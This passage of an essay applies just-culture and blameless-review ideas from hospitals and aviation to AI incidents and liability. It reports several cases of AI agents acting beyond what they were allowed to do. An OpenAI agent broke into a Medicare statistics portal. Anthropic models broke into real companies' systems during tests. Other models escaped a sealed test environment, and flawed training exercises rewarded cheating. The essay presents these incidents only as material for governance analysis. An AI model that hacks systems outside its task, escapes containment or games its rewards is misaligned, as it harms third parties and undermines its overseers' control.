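An investigator can nearly always find a culprit, and then has a reason to stop looking. Dobbe explains that people who run a system routinely depart from its written procedures, because they are short of time or have learned something the designers did not know. After an accident, an investigator can label any such departure an error. Hindsight makes it look worse, because the investigator knows the outcome and the operator did not.

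In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone, and most press coverage was about her. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, named her distraction as the probable cause. But it also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of drivers, and its failure to deal with the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works. If Uber had only replaced the driver, the next one would have faced the same long, dull shifts.

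Blaming the driver can also protect the manufacturer. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The company's first statement stressed that drivers must stay engaged. The NTSB found that the car's design let drivers disengage for long periods, and that the system could not recognise a truck crossing its path.

Leveson's alternative to a chain of events is a list of constraints, which are conditions the system must never violate. In the case of the hospital's AI agent, one constraint would be that no pump delivers more than the ordered dose. Investigators then identify everyone and everything that was supposed to enforce the constraint, such as the agent, the nurse on duty and the permission settings. They check four things about each:

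- whether it had the right goal
- whether it could act on the pump
- whether it could see what the pump was doing
- whether it had an accurate picture of how the pump and the agent behave

A nurse who sees the agent's commands only after the patient has received the dose fails the third check, however attentive she is. The fix is to show her the commands earlier, and someone at the hospital has to make that change. So this kind of review still assigns responsibility, but for future fixes rather than past conduct. Dobbe says people sometimes mistake the approach for a way to move accountability from humans to "the system", but argues that it has helped organisations define what each person must do.

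Reason and Marx made the second claim, about silence, for hospitals. Dobbe adds that fear is only one of the common reasons people do not use reporting systems. Others are a confusing form and hearing nothing back after making a report.

### Blameless reviews in software

Software companies adopted a version of this practice in the early 2010s. In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), John Allspaw described how the online marketplace Etsy let engineers who had caused an outage give a detailed account of what they did, saw and assumed, without fear of punishment. He argued that without those details nobody could understand how the failure happened, so it would happen again. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) tells reviewers to assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. It traces the practice to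 aviation and health care.

Anthropic invoked blameless review in July 2026, when it first explained the Claude break-ins. It later criticized the models' reasoning, which is consistent with that practice because a blameless review can still find a component defective. But the assumption of good intentions was meant for colleagues, who have little power and will be back at work the next day. Whether outsiders should assume the same of a company that reviews itself is a separate question.

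### What blame-free reviews recommend

Hospitals have used root cause analysis long enough to show what kinds of fixes it produces. Safety specialists rank fixes by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. In a ranking that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed, strong fixes change the equipment or the building, for example with a connector that cannot fit the wrong tube. Weak fixes include training, new policies and warning labels.

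*Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 analyses that an American academic medical centre carried out over eight years. In 106 of them, the review team proposed solutions, for a total of 731. The most common were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reinforcing existing policy (15.2%). Several types of event kept recurring even though the hospital had analysed them before. In *Are Root Cause Analyses Recommendations Effective and Sustainable?*, Hibbert and colleagues (2018) found much the same across 227 analyses from the Australian state of Victoria. They rated 8% of 1,137 recommendations as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. In 72% of the analyses, no recommendation was strong.

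Both studies rated remedies by type and did not measure how much harm each one prevented. Neither included a comparison group of hospitals that investigate by looking for culprits, so the studies are not evidence that blame would work better. They do show that a review can leave blame out of its findings and still aim its remedies at individuals. For example, after a mix-up between lookalike vials, a hospital may blame nobody but still respond by retraining its nurses.

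*The Problem with Root Cause Analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017), an essay rather than a study, suggests why this happens. It describes eight problems, including the pull of internal politics on the final report and the habit of analysing one incident in one organisation at a time. The hospital can retrain its staff by next month but cannot make a drug company redesign a vial. The essay also names the problem of many hands, in which so many organisations contribute to a hazard that none has both the duty and the power to remove it.

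AI companies will face the same temptation. The easiest fix after an agent misbehaves is to add a warning to its instructions, the equivalent of a poster on a hospital ward. The effect of such warnings wore off quickly in Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident. Cutting off the internet connection is a stronger fix because it works whether or not the model follows the warning. But a company that sells agents for their ability to use the internet will be reluctant to cut off access outside its own tests.

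### Whether people report more when they feel safe

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity from penalties for incidents they reported. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who worked for the Danish air traffic service, wrote in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) that the service received 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. But the same law made it an offence not to report, so the increase can't be credited to protection alone.

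The hospital evidence is weaker. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality runs a large survey of hospital staff, with questions on whether they think their mistakes are held against them. On average, 43% of answers were favourable in 2007 and 47% in 2018, while just culture spread widely. The hospitals in the survey change from year to year, so even that small rise may not be real. *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals* (Edwards, 2018) compared hospitals' reports of whether they had adopted just culture with survey scores and published measures of quality. Most hospitals had adopted it, but there was little sign that this had reduced the culture of blame or improved care. The study's design cannot show whether just culture failed or managers adopted it only on paper.

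The second explanation is plausible. Kumah's (2025) non-systematic review, *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, lists inconsistent managers among the main obstacles. When two nurses make the same mistake and only one is disciplined, their colleagues have reason to distrust the policy. Kumah notes that hospitals with large increases in reporting after adopting just culture often credit leadership, training and consistent application. Those are the hospitals' own explanations, and hospitals where reporting didn't change have less reason to publish.

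Mersey Care, a mental health and community trust in north-west England, is the best-known success. From 2016 its managers replaced many disciplinary investigations with a restorative approach, in which they ask who has been hurt, what those people need, and whose job it is to meet those needs. *Restorative Just Culture* (Kaur, De Boer and colleagues, 2019) reported fewer suspensions and dismissals, better staff experience, and an economic benefit of about £2.5 million, or roughly 1% of the trust's total costs. This was a before-and-after study of one trust with no comparison group. Its authors included the trust's chief executive, its head of human resources and Sidney Dekker, the safety researcher whose ideas the trust was applying. The study mainly measured benefits to staff and budgets, and did not establish whether patients came to less harm.

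The evidence supports part of the case. Legal protection combined with a duty to report can produce many more reports, and hospitals probably treat staff better when they take a restorative approach. There is much less evidence that either one reduces injuries.

### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

RaDonda Vaught was the nurse who injected the wrong drug in the Tennessee case. Her patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Charlene Murphey, died in December 2017. Vaught told colleagues about the mistake as soon as she learned of it and never disputed making it. In March 2022 a Nashville jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and in May a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

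Vaught's case is a strong example for opponents of blame. She reported her error, as reporting policies require, and prosecutors used her own statements against her. The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict would discourage nurses from reporting mistakes. In 2024, Kentucky's legislature responded to similar worries by passing a law that protects health workers from prosecution for most unintended errors.

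The evidence that nurses report fewer errors because of the verdict is weak. It consists mainly of warnings from professional bodies and nurses' statements about what they would do in future. A proper test would compare error reports before and after March 2022, in Tennessee and in states where the case got less attention, and would account for the pandemic, which disrupted hospital staffing and record-keeping in the same years. The fear is reasonable because Leape had already linked underreporting to punishment, but nobody has shown how much this conviction added to underreporting.

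The hospital's conduct received less attention than the nurse's. Vanderbilt did not report the drug error to state or federal regulators as required. It also reached a confidential settlement with the family, and the error became public only after an anonymous tip in 2018 brought in federal inspectors. Brett Kelman, who covered the trial for Kaiser Health News, reported testimony that state investigators thought the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility" for the death. Prosecutors charged only Vaught, who had disclosed the error.

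### When the one who must report is a company

Hospitals protect staff who report errors partly because they know things nobody else knows, and fear may keep them quiet. Staff such as nurses also have little control over the conditions that led to the error, and they gain nothing from the risks the hospital takes. An AI company, too, has information nobody else has and may withhold it for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. But the company chose the conditions that led to the harm, holds nearly all the evidence, and profits when its agents reach customers sooner.

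Irish health services encourage After Action Reviews, which are short, blame-free discussions of what staff expected, what happened and why the two differed. In *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care*, McCarthy (2025) argues that these are the wrong response to serious violence or abuse, which needs a full investigation. When one care home resident attacks another and lacks the capacity to understand or intend the act, she considers the organisation's accountability paramount, because it decides how residents live together and how many staff are on duty. An AI agent is arguably more like such a resident than like a nurse. Even if nobody can establish what the agent understood, investigators can still examine the organisation that decided where to deploy it and who would monitor it.

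The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures modelled on aviation's safety databases, gives some idea of how companies behave when disclosure is voluntary. In 2023 its editors began to label official responses from the developers and deployers involved. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 of the database's incidents and the 4,743 reports attached to them. The editors had labelled 163 reports as responses, but only five were official, proactive statements from a responsible company. None of the five had enough technical detail for others to learn from. Companies more often commented when a journalist or regulator approached them, and many of those comments blamed someone else. For example, when a hospital's sepsis prediction tool made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could tailor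 it.

Knowing who was responsible did little to produce a response. The same company was both developer and deployer in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with any labelled response. Regulators made a difference when a harm to users fell under an existing law, because large technology companies then had to engage with it. When no law applied, the companies mostly offered a superficial statement or nothing.

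The database relies on press coverage, mostly in English, so Richards and colleagues do not treat their percentages as representative of all AI failures. Defenders of blame-free reporting can also object that the database does not test their idea. It offers companies no confidentiality or protection from lawsuits, and under those conditions their theory predicts silence. That objection is fair, but they still have to explain how much protection a company would need before it volunteered damaging information.

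### Twelve weeks before Australia was told

In June 2026 OpenAI was training an internal model that lacked the safeguards of its public products. The company had assigned an agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

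OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. That was 12 weeks after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI first documented it.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure took "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to finish its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account. It conceded that it should have shared preliminary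 findings sooner. If that explanation is true, fear of punishment did not cause the delay, and a promise of leniency would not have made OpenAI send the email sooner, though a deadline might have.

The email also shows how much Services Australia depended on OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that its own review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records or personal information. Services Australia staff confirmed the weakness in the agency's portal within five days of the email, but only OpenAI held the full record of what the agent had done and why.

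Leveson's approach is also useful here, because the delay continued after OpenAI emailed the government. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were "inadequate". An inquiry that looked only for a culprit could have stopped there, but the review also found that the government had designed its own procedures for malicious attacks and not for novel incidents of this kind.

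PM&C still addressed consequences. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits. It also argued that competition to build more capable systems gives companies a reason to hurry, so regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety. Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations. They include options for a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI has since promised to report incidents immediately. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, outlined that change to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI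 apology to parliament means for your business*.

### Reporting duties with deadlines

Lawmakers elsewhere had already set legal deadlines. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but does not give New York's deadline. The Paypers reported that deadline and the law's start date, 1 January 2027, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

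| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, and so materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
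| New York, RAISE Act | The same events as California | 72 hours |

On the facts OpenAI has given, the Medicare breach would probably not have counted under any of the three laws. Nobody died or was injured, the portal kept running, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived its developer. Article 73 also applies only to high-risk systems on the market, and this was an internal model in training. If the breach had counted, OpenAI, which took 29 days, would have missed every deadline.

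Safety specialists most want to hear about the near misses that these definitions leave out. Pilots and nurses report near misses because the same weakness may do real damage next time. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European definition excludes near misses because it is based on harm that has already happened. California's definition covers one kind of warning sign, a model that behaves deceptively. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI.

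A wider duty to report also has drawbacks. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed incident reporting at a closed meeting in London. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises their views, punitive rules discourage disclosure, purely voluntary schemes miss serious harms, and mandatory schemes tend to produce reports that companies write only to comply. The think tank proposes making reports compulsory for severe incidents and opening voluntary channels for near misses. It also proposes exemptions from competition law so that companies can share safety information, and trusted intermediaries to pass on anonymised reports.

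### Protected reports alongside compulsory ones

American hospitals have worked under a similar division for two decades. *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine's 1999 report, recommended mandatory reporting to the states when patients die or suffer serious harm, and confidential voluntary reporting for less serious events. Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005 to protect voluntary reporting. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, and lawyers generally cannot obtain that analysis or use it in court. The protection does not cover the patient's medical record or other original documents, and the hospital must still make any reports the state requires.

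Hospitals have tested that boundary in court. The supreme courts of Kentucky (2014) and Florida (2017) refused to let them withhold incident reports that state law required them to produce, even when they had also sent those reports to a patient safety organisation. The law can protect candid discussion of why things went wrong while keeping the facts it requires available.

European aviation law protects the individual reporter and sets a deadline for the organisation, a distinction that matters more for AI. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers and engineers must report serious occurrences to their organisation within 72 hours, and the organisation then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, except for wilful misconduct or an extreme disregard of an obvious risk.

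Lawmakers could apply the same arrangement to AI. An engineer who left a test connected to the internet could say so without losing her job. Her employer would have to give a regulator the dates, a list of affected systems and the record of the agent's actions, and delaying would not earn it leniency. California's SB 53 already includes parts of this arrangement. It protects whistleblowers and exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it does not exempt companies from penalties.

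This reply answers most of the worry about silence, because the argument from fear applies to people who can lose their livelihoods, not to the firms that employ them. The reply is weaker when outsiders cannot tell that anything has happened. A hospital patient has a chart, a family and often a visible injury, and an anonymous tip can bring inspectors, as it did at Vanderbilt. Services Australia learned of the intrusion into its portal only from OpenAI's email, and OpenAI had found it only by reviewing old training runs.

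## The case for grading developers, deployers and operators separately

After a company has reported what its agent did, someone still has to judge the developer who trained the agent, the deployer who gave it access and the operator who was supposed to be watching it. One way is to treat each of them as a hospital treats a nurse. Investigators would grade each party's conduct separately as human error, at-risk behaviour or reckless behaviour, and would not grade the agent.

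*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) gives a reason for leaving the agent out of the grading. Singhal argues that people who report that a model has "gone rogue" hold the model responsible for the failure, even where the law would not, and overlook those who built and deployed it. Singhal wants incident reports to cover who decided, as well as what the model did.

Nobody seems to have published grades of this kind for an AI incident. The nearest attempts come from European air traffic control. In *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence*, the controllers Baumgartner and Malakis (2023) ask who is to blame when a colleague gets a peculiar suggestion from an AI assistant and something goes wrong. European law protects controllers whose conduct is "commensurate with their experience and training". Controllers get no formal training in AI, so Baumgartner and Malakis think it would be hard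 to blame a controller. They hold the organisation responsible but do not say how to judge it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle*, Franchina (2023) calls it unfair, and even unethical, to put all the responsibility on the humans who oversee an AI system, but does not grade the other parties either. The grades that follow therefore extend hospital practice, and no investigator has adopted them.

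### One changed dose

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to adjust drug doses. A doctor orders 350 milligrams of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage hearing and the kidneys, for a patient who weighs 70 kilograms. A clerk has entered her weight in pounds, as 154, without the unit. The agent assumes kilograms and raises the dose to 770 milligrams. The patient permanently loses some of her hearing.

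Three decisions let the dose through:

- The developer's testers had noticed that the model guesses missing units. They rated the hazard as minor, because they expected a human to check every dose, and mentioned it deep in the technical documentation.
- The hospital had at first let the agent only suggest changes, which a pharmacist then typed in. Pharmacists accepted 98% of the suggestions in three months, so a hospital committee let the agent change orders itself once a pharmacist clicked "approve". The committee also dropped a rule that a second pharmacist must confirm any change of more than 25%.
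- The pharmacist, eleven hours into a twelve-hour shift, approved the change without reading it. She and her colleagues did the same with most of the 160 requests that arrived each shift.

### Causing a harm and answering for it

All of these people are "responsible" for the overdose in some sense. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of the word, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

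- Causal responsibility means being a cause of the event, though not necessarily the main one. The York test is whether the contribution was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the event. The agent, the pharmacist, the hospital and the developer all qualify, and so does the clerk.
- Role responsibility means having a task or a duty that comes with a position. The pharmacist's was to check doses, the hospital's to set safe permissions, and the developer's to test the model and disclose its hazards.
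- Legal liability means that the law can punish the actor or make it pay.
- Moral responsibility requires a cause, control and knowledge. The actor must have been practically able to choose otherwise, must not have acted in ignorance, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame requires one thing more, that the actor fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but cannot be legally or morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act differently. Companies can be responsible in all four of these senses.

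A person is not to blame for a harm just because they caused it or had the job of preventing it. In the York group's example, the remote operator of a crewless ship sees a collision coming just as the connection fails. The ship switches to its AI system, which cannot identify the other vessel because salt has covered the cameras, and several sailors die. The operator had a duty to steer the ship away but could not, so they are not morally responsible for failing to do it. They may be morally responsible for not warning the other crew, if they could have done so. The ship's owner could have had the cameras cleaned and could have foreseen what might happen if they were not.

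Marx's three grades fit the tests of control and knowledge fairly well, since they depend on whether the person made a choice and whether they saw the danger. Applied to the three roles, the grades would look like this:

| Party | Human error | At-risk behaviour | Reckless behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Testers run sensible checks and misread a result | Staff record a hazard, underrate it and release the model | Managers know that the hazard could badly injure people and release the model with no fix or warning | Test logs, risk ratings, release approvals, staff objections and the replies |
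| Deployer | A technician selects the wrong permission | A committee removes a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong so far | A committee removes it despite a credible warning that someone will be hurt | Settings history, minutes, supplier's warnings, near-miss reports |
| Operator | A pharmacist reads the request but misreads the number | A pharmacist approves requests unread, as colleagues do | A pharmacist sees that the dose is dangerous and approves it anyway | Approval times, what the screen showed, colleagues' logs, rosters, interviews |

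*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, a later paper by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, replaces blame with "answerability". An actor is answerable for something if others can fairly ask it to justify what it did, and whether it deserves blame depends on its reasons. They made the change partly because some risk always remains, and a developer who took every reasonable care may not deserve blame for an accident. So a grade should come at the end of an inquiry, after each party has had the chance to explain itself.

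### Changing one fact at a time

On the facts given, all three parties' conduct is at-risk, because each made a choice and underestimated the risk. Changing one fact usually changes only one party's grade.

| Fact changed | Pharmacist | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At-risk | At-risk | At-risk |
| The pharmacist read the request, but the screen showed only "dose updated for weight" | Human error at most | At-risk | At-risk |
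| The pharmacist saw the new dose, knew it was dangerous, and approved it to leave on time | Reckless | At-risk | At-risk |
| A technician widened the permissions and switched off the second check by mistake | At-risk | Human error | At-risk |
| The committee had read two near-miss reports and a pharmacist's warning that someone would be hurt | At-risk | Reckless | At-risk |
| The developer's testers ran sensible checks and never saw the model guess a unit | At-risk | At-risk | Human error at most |
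| The developer's managers knew that the guess could injure patients and cut the warning to protect a sale | At-risk | At-risk | Reckless |
| A nurse noticed the dose and did not give it | At-risk | At-risk | At-risk |

In the last row the patient is unharmed, but no grade changes because the grades measure conduct, not outcome. A court that divides fault by percentage can raise one party's share only by lowering another's, whereas an investigator can grade the developer reckless without improving the hospital's grade. The hospital didn't know about the missing warning, but it had still removed a check without finding out what the check was catching.

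### The pharmacist and the crumple zone

The pharmacist is the easiest of the three to blame, because the approval log records her name and when she clicked. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the system.

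One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and for weeks news coverage focused on human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level the operators needed to know, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that set off the accident but had kept the reactor running.

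English law also makes it easier to sue the doctor than the software company. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that a patient can sue a doctor for ordinary negligence with comparatively little evidence. To sue the company, the patient has to find and prove a defect in a system that even experts cannot easily interpret. The hospital usually pays the damages for a doctor's negligence, but only if the court finds the doctor at fault.

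Separate grading protects the pharmacist only if the investigator examines her job before her conduct. Porter and colleagues suggest that a fair role should be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If a proper check takes two minutes, 160 checks take more than five hours, and she also has to dispense drugs and answer calls from the wards. Although she could have read this request, nobody could have read all 160 and done the rest of the job as the hospital designed it. A substitution test would show that her colleagues click through too. If the hospital put her on a sixth night in a row, her fatigue is a system failure, but if she came straight from a second job and told nobody, that was her own choice.

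Software developers already deal with this kind of approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. Missing or inadequate review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports only cover cases where files were damaged, so they don't show how often people approve actions safely.

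According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, because people who see many prompts start to approve them without looking. This matters for the developer's grade because the testers in the invented case called the hazard minor on the assumption that a human would check every dose, and they could reasonably have foreseen that the human would stop checking.

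The University of Maryland Medical System adapted Reason's questions into a decision tree that includes a safeguard, the instruction "Also assess for system failure", under each of human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour (UMMS, 2020). A version for AI incidents could also withhold the operator's grade until the investigator has graded the deployer and the developer. Otherwise the pharmacist's grade will come first, because her evidence takes an afternoon to collect and evidence about the deployer and developer may take months.

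### The hospital's choice and its peers

The committee's main evidence was that pharmacists had accepted 98% of the agent's suggestions. It took this to indicate accuracy, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which is about software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The committee could have checked a sample of the accepted doses. It could also have asked pharmacists to confirm only the large or irreversible changes, so they had time to read each one. Microsoft argued for something similar in the same US consultation.

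To apply the substitution test to a hospital, an investigator would ask whether another competent hospital would have widened the permissions on the same evidence. Investigators have little to compare an American hospital with. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, write that it is unclear who should set the rules, validate the models and pay when things go wrong. They describe new guidance from the Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI. The federal agency AHRQ advises hospitals to define what counts as an AI safety event, to give staff a way to flag worrying outputs, and to compare a system's performance with the vendor's figures. With guidance like this, an investigator can compare the hospital's conduct with what competent people have recommended, even if few hospitals follow the recommendations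 yet.

That helps with a weakness the substitution test already has in hospitals, which is that a shortcut becomes easier to excuse as more people take it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same thing happens to whole organisations. Engineers had seen damage to the space shuttle's rubber seals on flights before Challenger broke up in 1986. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until anyone who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe. The managers who approved Challenger's last launch sincerely believed it was safe.

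Under the hospital definitions, that belief makes the decision at-risk behaviour, and the response is coaching. The grade describes what the decision-makers understood and need not limit how much they have to change, though coaching looks far too lenient for a decision that killed seven astronauts. A quiet word with a manager isn't enough to change an organisation, so the coaching would have to be compulsory. The organisation would have to restore the second check by a given date and show a regulator that it works. The grade would also rise if the hospital repeated the behaviour after a finding that its approval step doesn't work, because it could no longer say that it failed to see the risk.

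### What a developer knew

A developer has even fewer peers than a hospital. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and they compete under similar pressures. If all of them release models with known hazards listed deep in the documentation, each company passes the substitution test. Barkett and colleagues warn that where no mature standard exists, industry practice becomes the baseline. Ryan and colleagues cite a count of more than 400 AI standards but find little consensus or evidence on what good practice is.

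Investigators could also compare what happened with the developer's own written policy, since a company that breaks its own release rules can hardly claim it didn't know what was expected. Another comparison is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Companies in hazardous industries already prepare safety cases, and Ryan and colleagues recommend adding diagrams that show who held which responsibility. A safety case for the dosing agent would have had to state that a human checks every dose and give evidence for it. The hospital could then have seen that widening the agent's permissions would invalidate the argument.

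A harder problem is that nobody in a company may know enough to be reckless. Suppose one of the developer's testers knew that the model guesses units, and a salesperson knew that hospitals would use it to set doses, but the two never spoke, so neither saw the danger to patients. Barkett and colleagues use the term "structural secrecy" for the way the ordinary division of labour keeps safety information from the people with the authority to act on it. The York framework doesn't solve this problem, because Porter and colleagues treat a company's moral agency as ultimately that of its members.

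Role responsibility partly solves this problem. The manager who approves a release is responsible for finding out what the testers know and how customers will use the model, and must answer for not asking. If the company gave nobody that job, the executives who designed the process are responsible for the omission. In most such cases the grade would be at-risk, because the manager or executive underrated the danger of not asking.

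Barkett and colleagues also propose that companies document every safety objection, answer it in writing, and escalate it outside the management chain that is under pressure to release. Investigators could then see who knew what. A company might respond by discouraging staff from writing objections down, so a missing record should count against the company.

Sidney Dekker, whose ideas Mersey Care applied, doubts that anyone can grade other people's conduct reliably. In O'Reilly's *A Just Culture in Your Organization*, he calls such grading "only apparently simple" because it depends on assumptions about people's intentions, awareness and choices. A company's awareness may be easier to establish than a nurse's in one respect, since committees keep minutes and engineers write test reports, but the company owns those records. Richards and colleagues could identify both the developer and the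 deployer in 71.5% of the incidents in their database, but almost never found a detailed account from either. Outsiders can therefore usually name the parties but seldom have the evidence to grade them. Singhal would require developers that keep their practices closed to prove that their models did not cause a reported harm.

### The 2026 tests, graded on the public record

Unusually, the organisations involved in the hacking tests of summer 2026 published a good deal about their own decisions. Internet access was accidental in Anthropic's case and deliberate in AISI's, a difference that matters under just culture.

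On the public facts, nobody at Anthropic or at Irregular, which built the tests, chose to expose real companies to attack, so leaving the connection open was human error. But an error like this does damage only if no other safeguard stops it. Anthropic conceded in August that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished. If somebody chose these practices, they are closer to at-risk behaviour; if they developed without a decision, they are closer to system failure. Neither company has published enough to establish which it was, or to divide the fault between them.

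Anthropic was also the developer. Like the dosing agent's developer, it knew about the general tendencies before the tests and had disclosed them. It had described both motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task in documents published with earlier models. A finding of recklessness would require that someone at Anthropic expected a model to break into a real company, and nothing public shows that anyone did.

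Anthropic suspects that flawed training exercises, some of which rewarded cheating, contributed to the incidents. In April it stopped making other changes to its exercises for about a month so that it could fix them, and it flagged more than 10% of those in use. That does not look like conscious disregard. But human reviewers had also dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed exercises stayed in use for longer. Anthropic has not said whether the reviewers honestly misjudged those warnings, which would be human error, or habitually dismissed warnings to keep up with their work, which would be at-risk behaviour.

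AISI was both deployer and operator, and it opened the internet connection on purpose, so that decision was not human error. AISI says it had weighed the risk for earlier models and found it acceptable, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. The out-of-bounds activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on the 28th. AISI's conduct closely matches the standard description of at-risk behaviour, in which a once defensible choice becomes a habit while the danger grows.

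AISI's decision therefore gets a worse grade than Anthropic's open connection, even though Anthropic's models got into real companies' systems and AISI found no resulting harm. Anyone who uses a method that ignores outcomes has to accept such results.

A finding of recklessness would need evidence that someone at AISI saw the danger and went ahead. AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity. But in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, which prompted Anthropic's own investigation. AISI does not say in its public summary whether its staff knew about that disclosure before their tests began, or whether they reconsidered the connection. If they knew and discussed it, the minutes of that discussion could raise or lower the grade.

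AISI would probably pass a substitution test based on what other evaluators were doing, because it describes its settings as "common practice in frontier AI evaluations". A comparison with its own other evaluations is less favourable, because AISI reports that it already uses fine-grained network controls in all of them, though it does not say when it started.

The standard has since become stricter. In August Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, check the configuration before each evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, state the limits in the prompt, and monitor the test as it runs. An evaluator that now left a connection open and unmonitored would find it much harder to call that common practice.

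## The case for letting courts divide liability

Grading conduct in this way would not compensate the patient who lost part of her hearing. She may need hearing aids and compensation for lost earnings whether the hospital's conduct was at-risk or reckless. One answer is for investigators to review the incident so that others can learn from it, as NHS England already requires for hospital incidents, and for courts to decide who pays. The prospect of paying should also make companies more careful.

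A court can divide liability without deciding what an AI agent knew or intended. Under American law an AI system is not a legal person, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. It cannot be a defendant, bear legal fault or pay anyone, so the injured person has to trace the system's actions to a human or a company.

### Negligence and product liability

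A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to do what a reasonable person or company would have done, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. American courts often apply a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, in which a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

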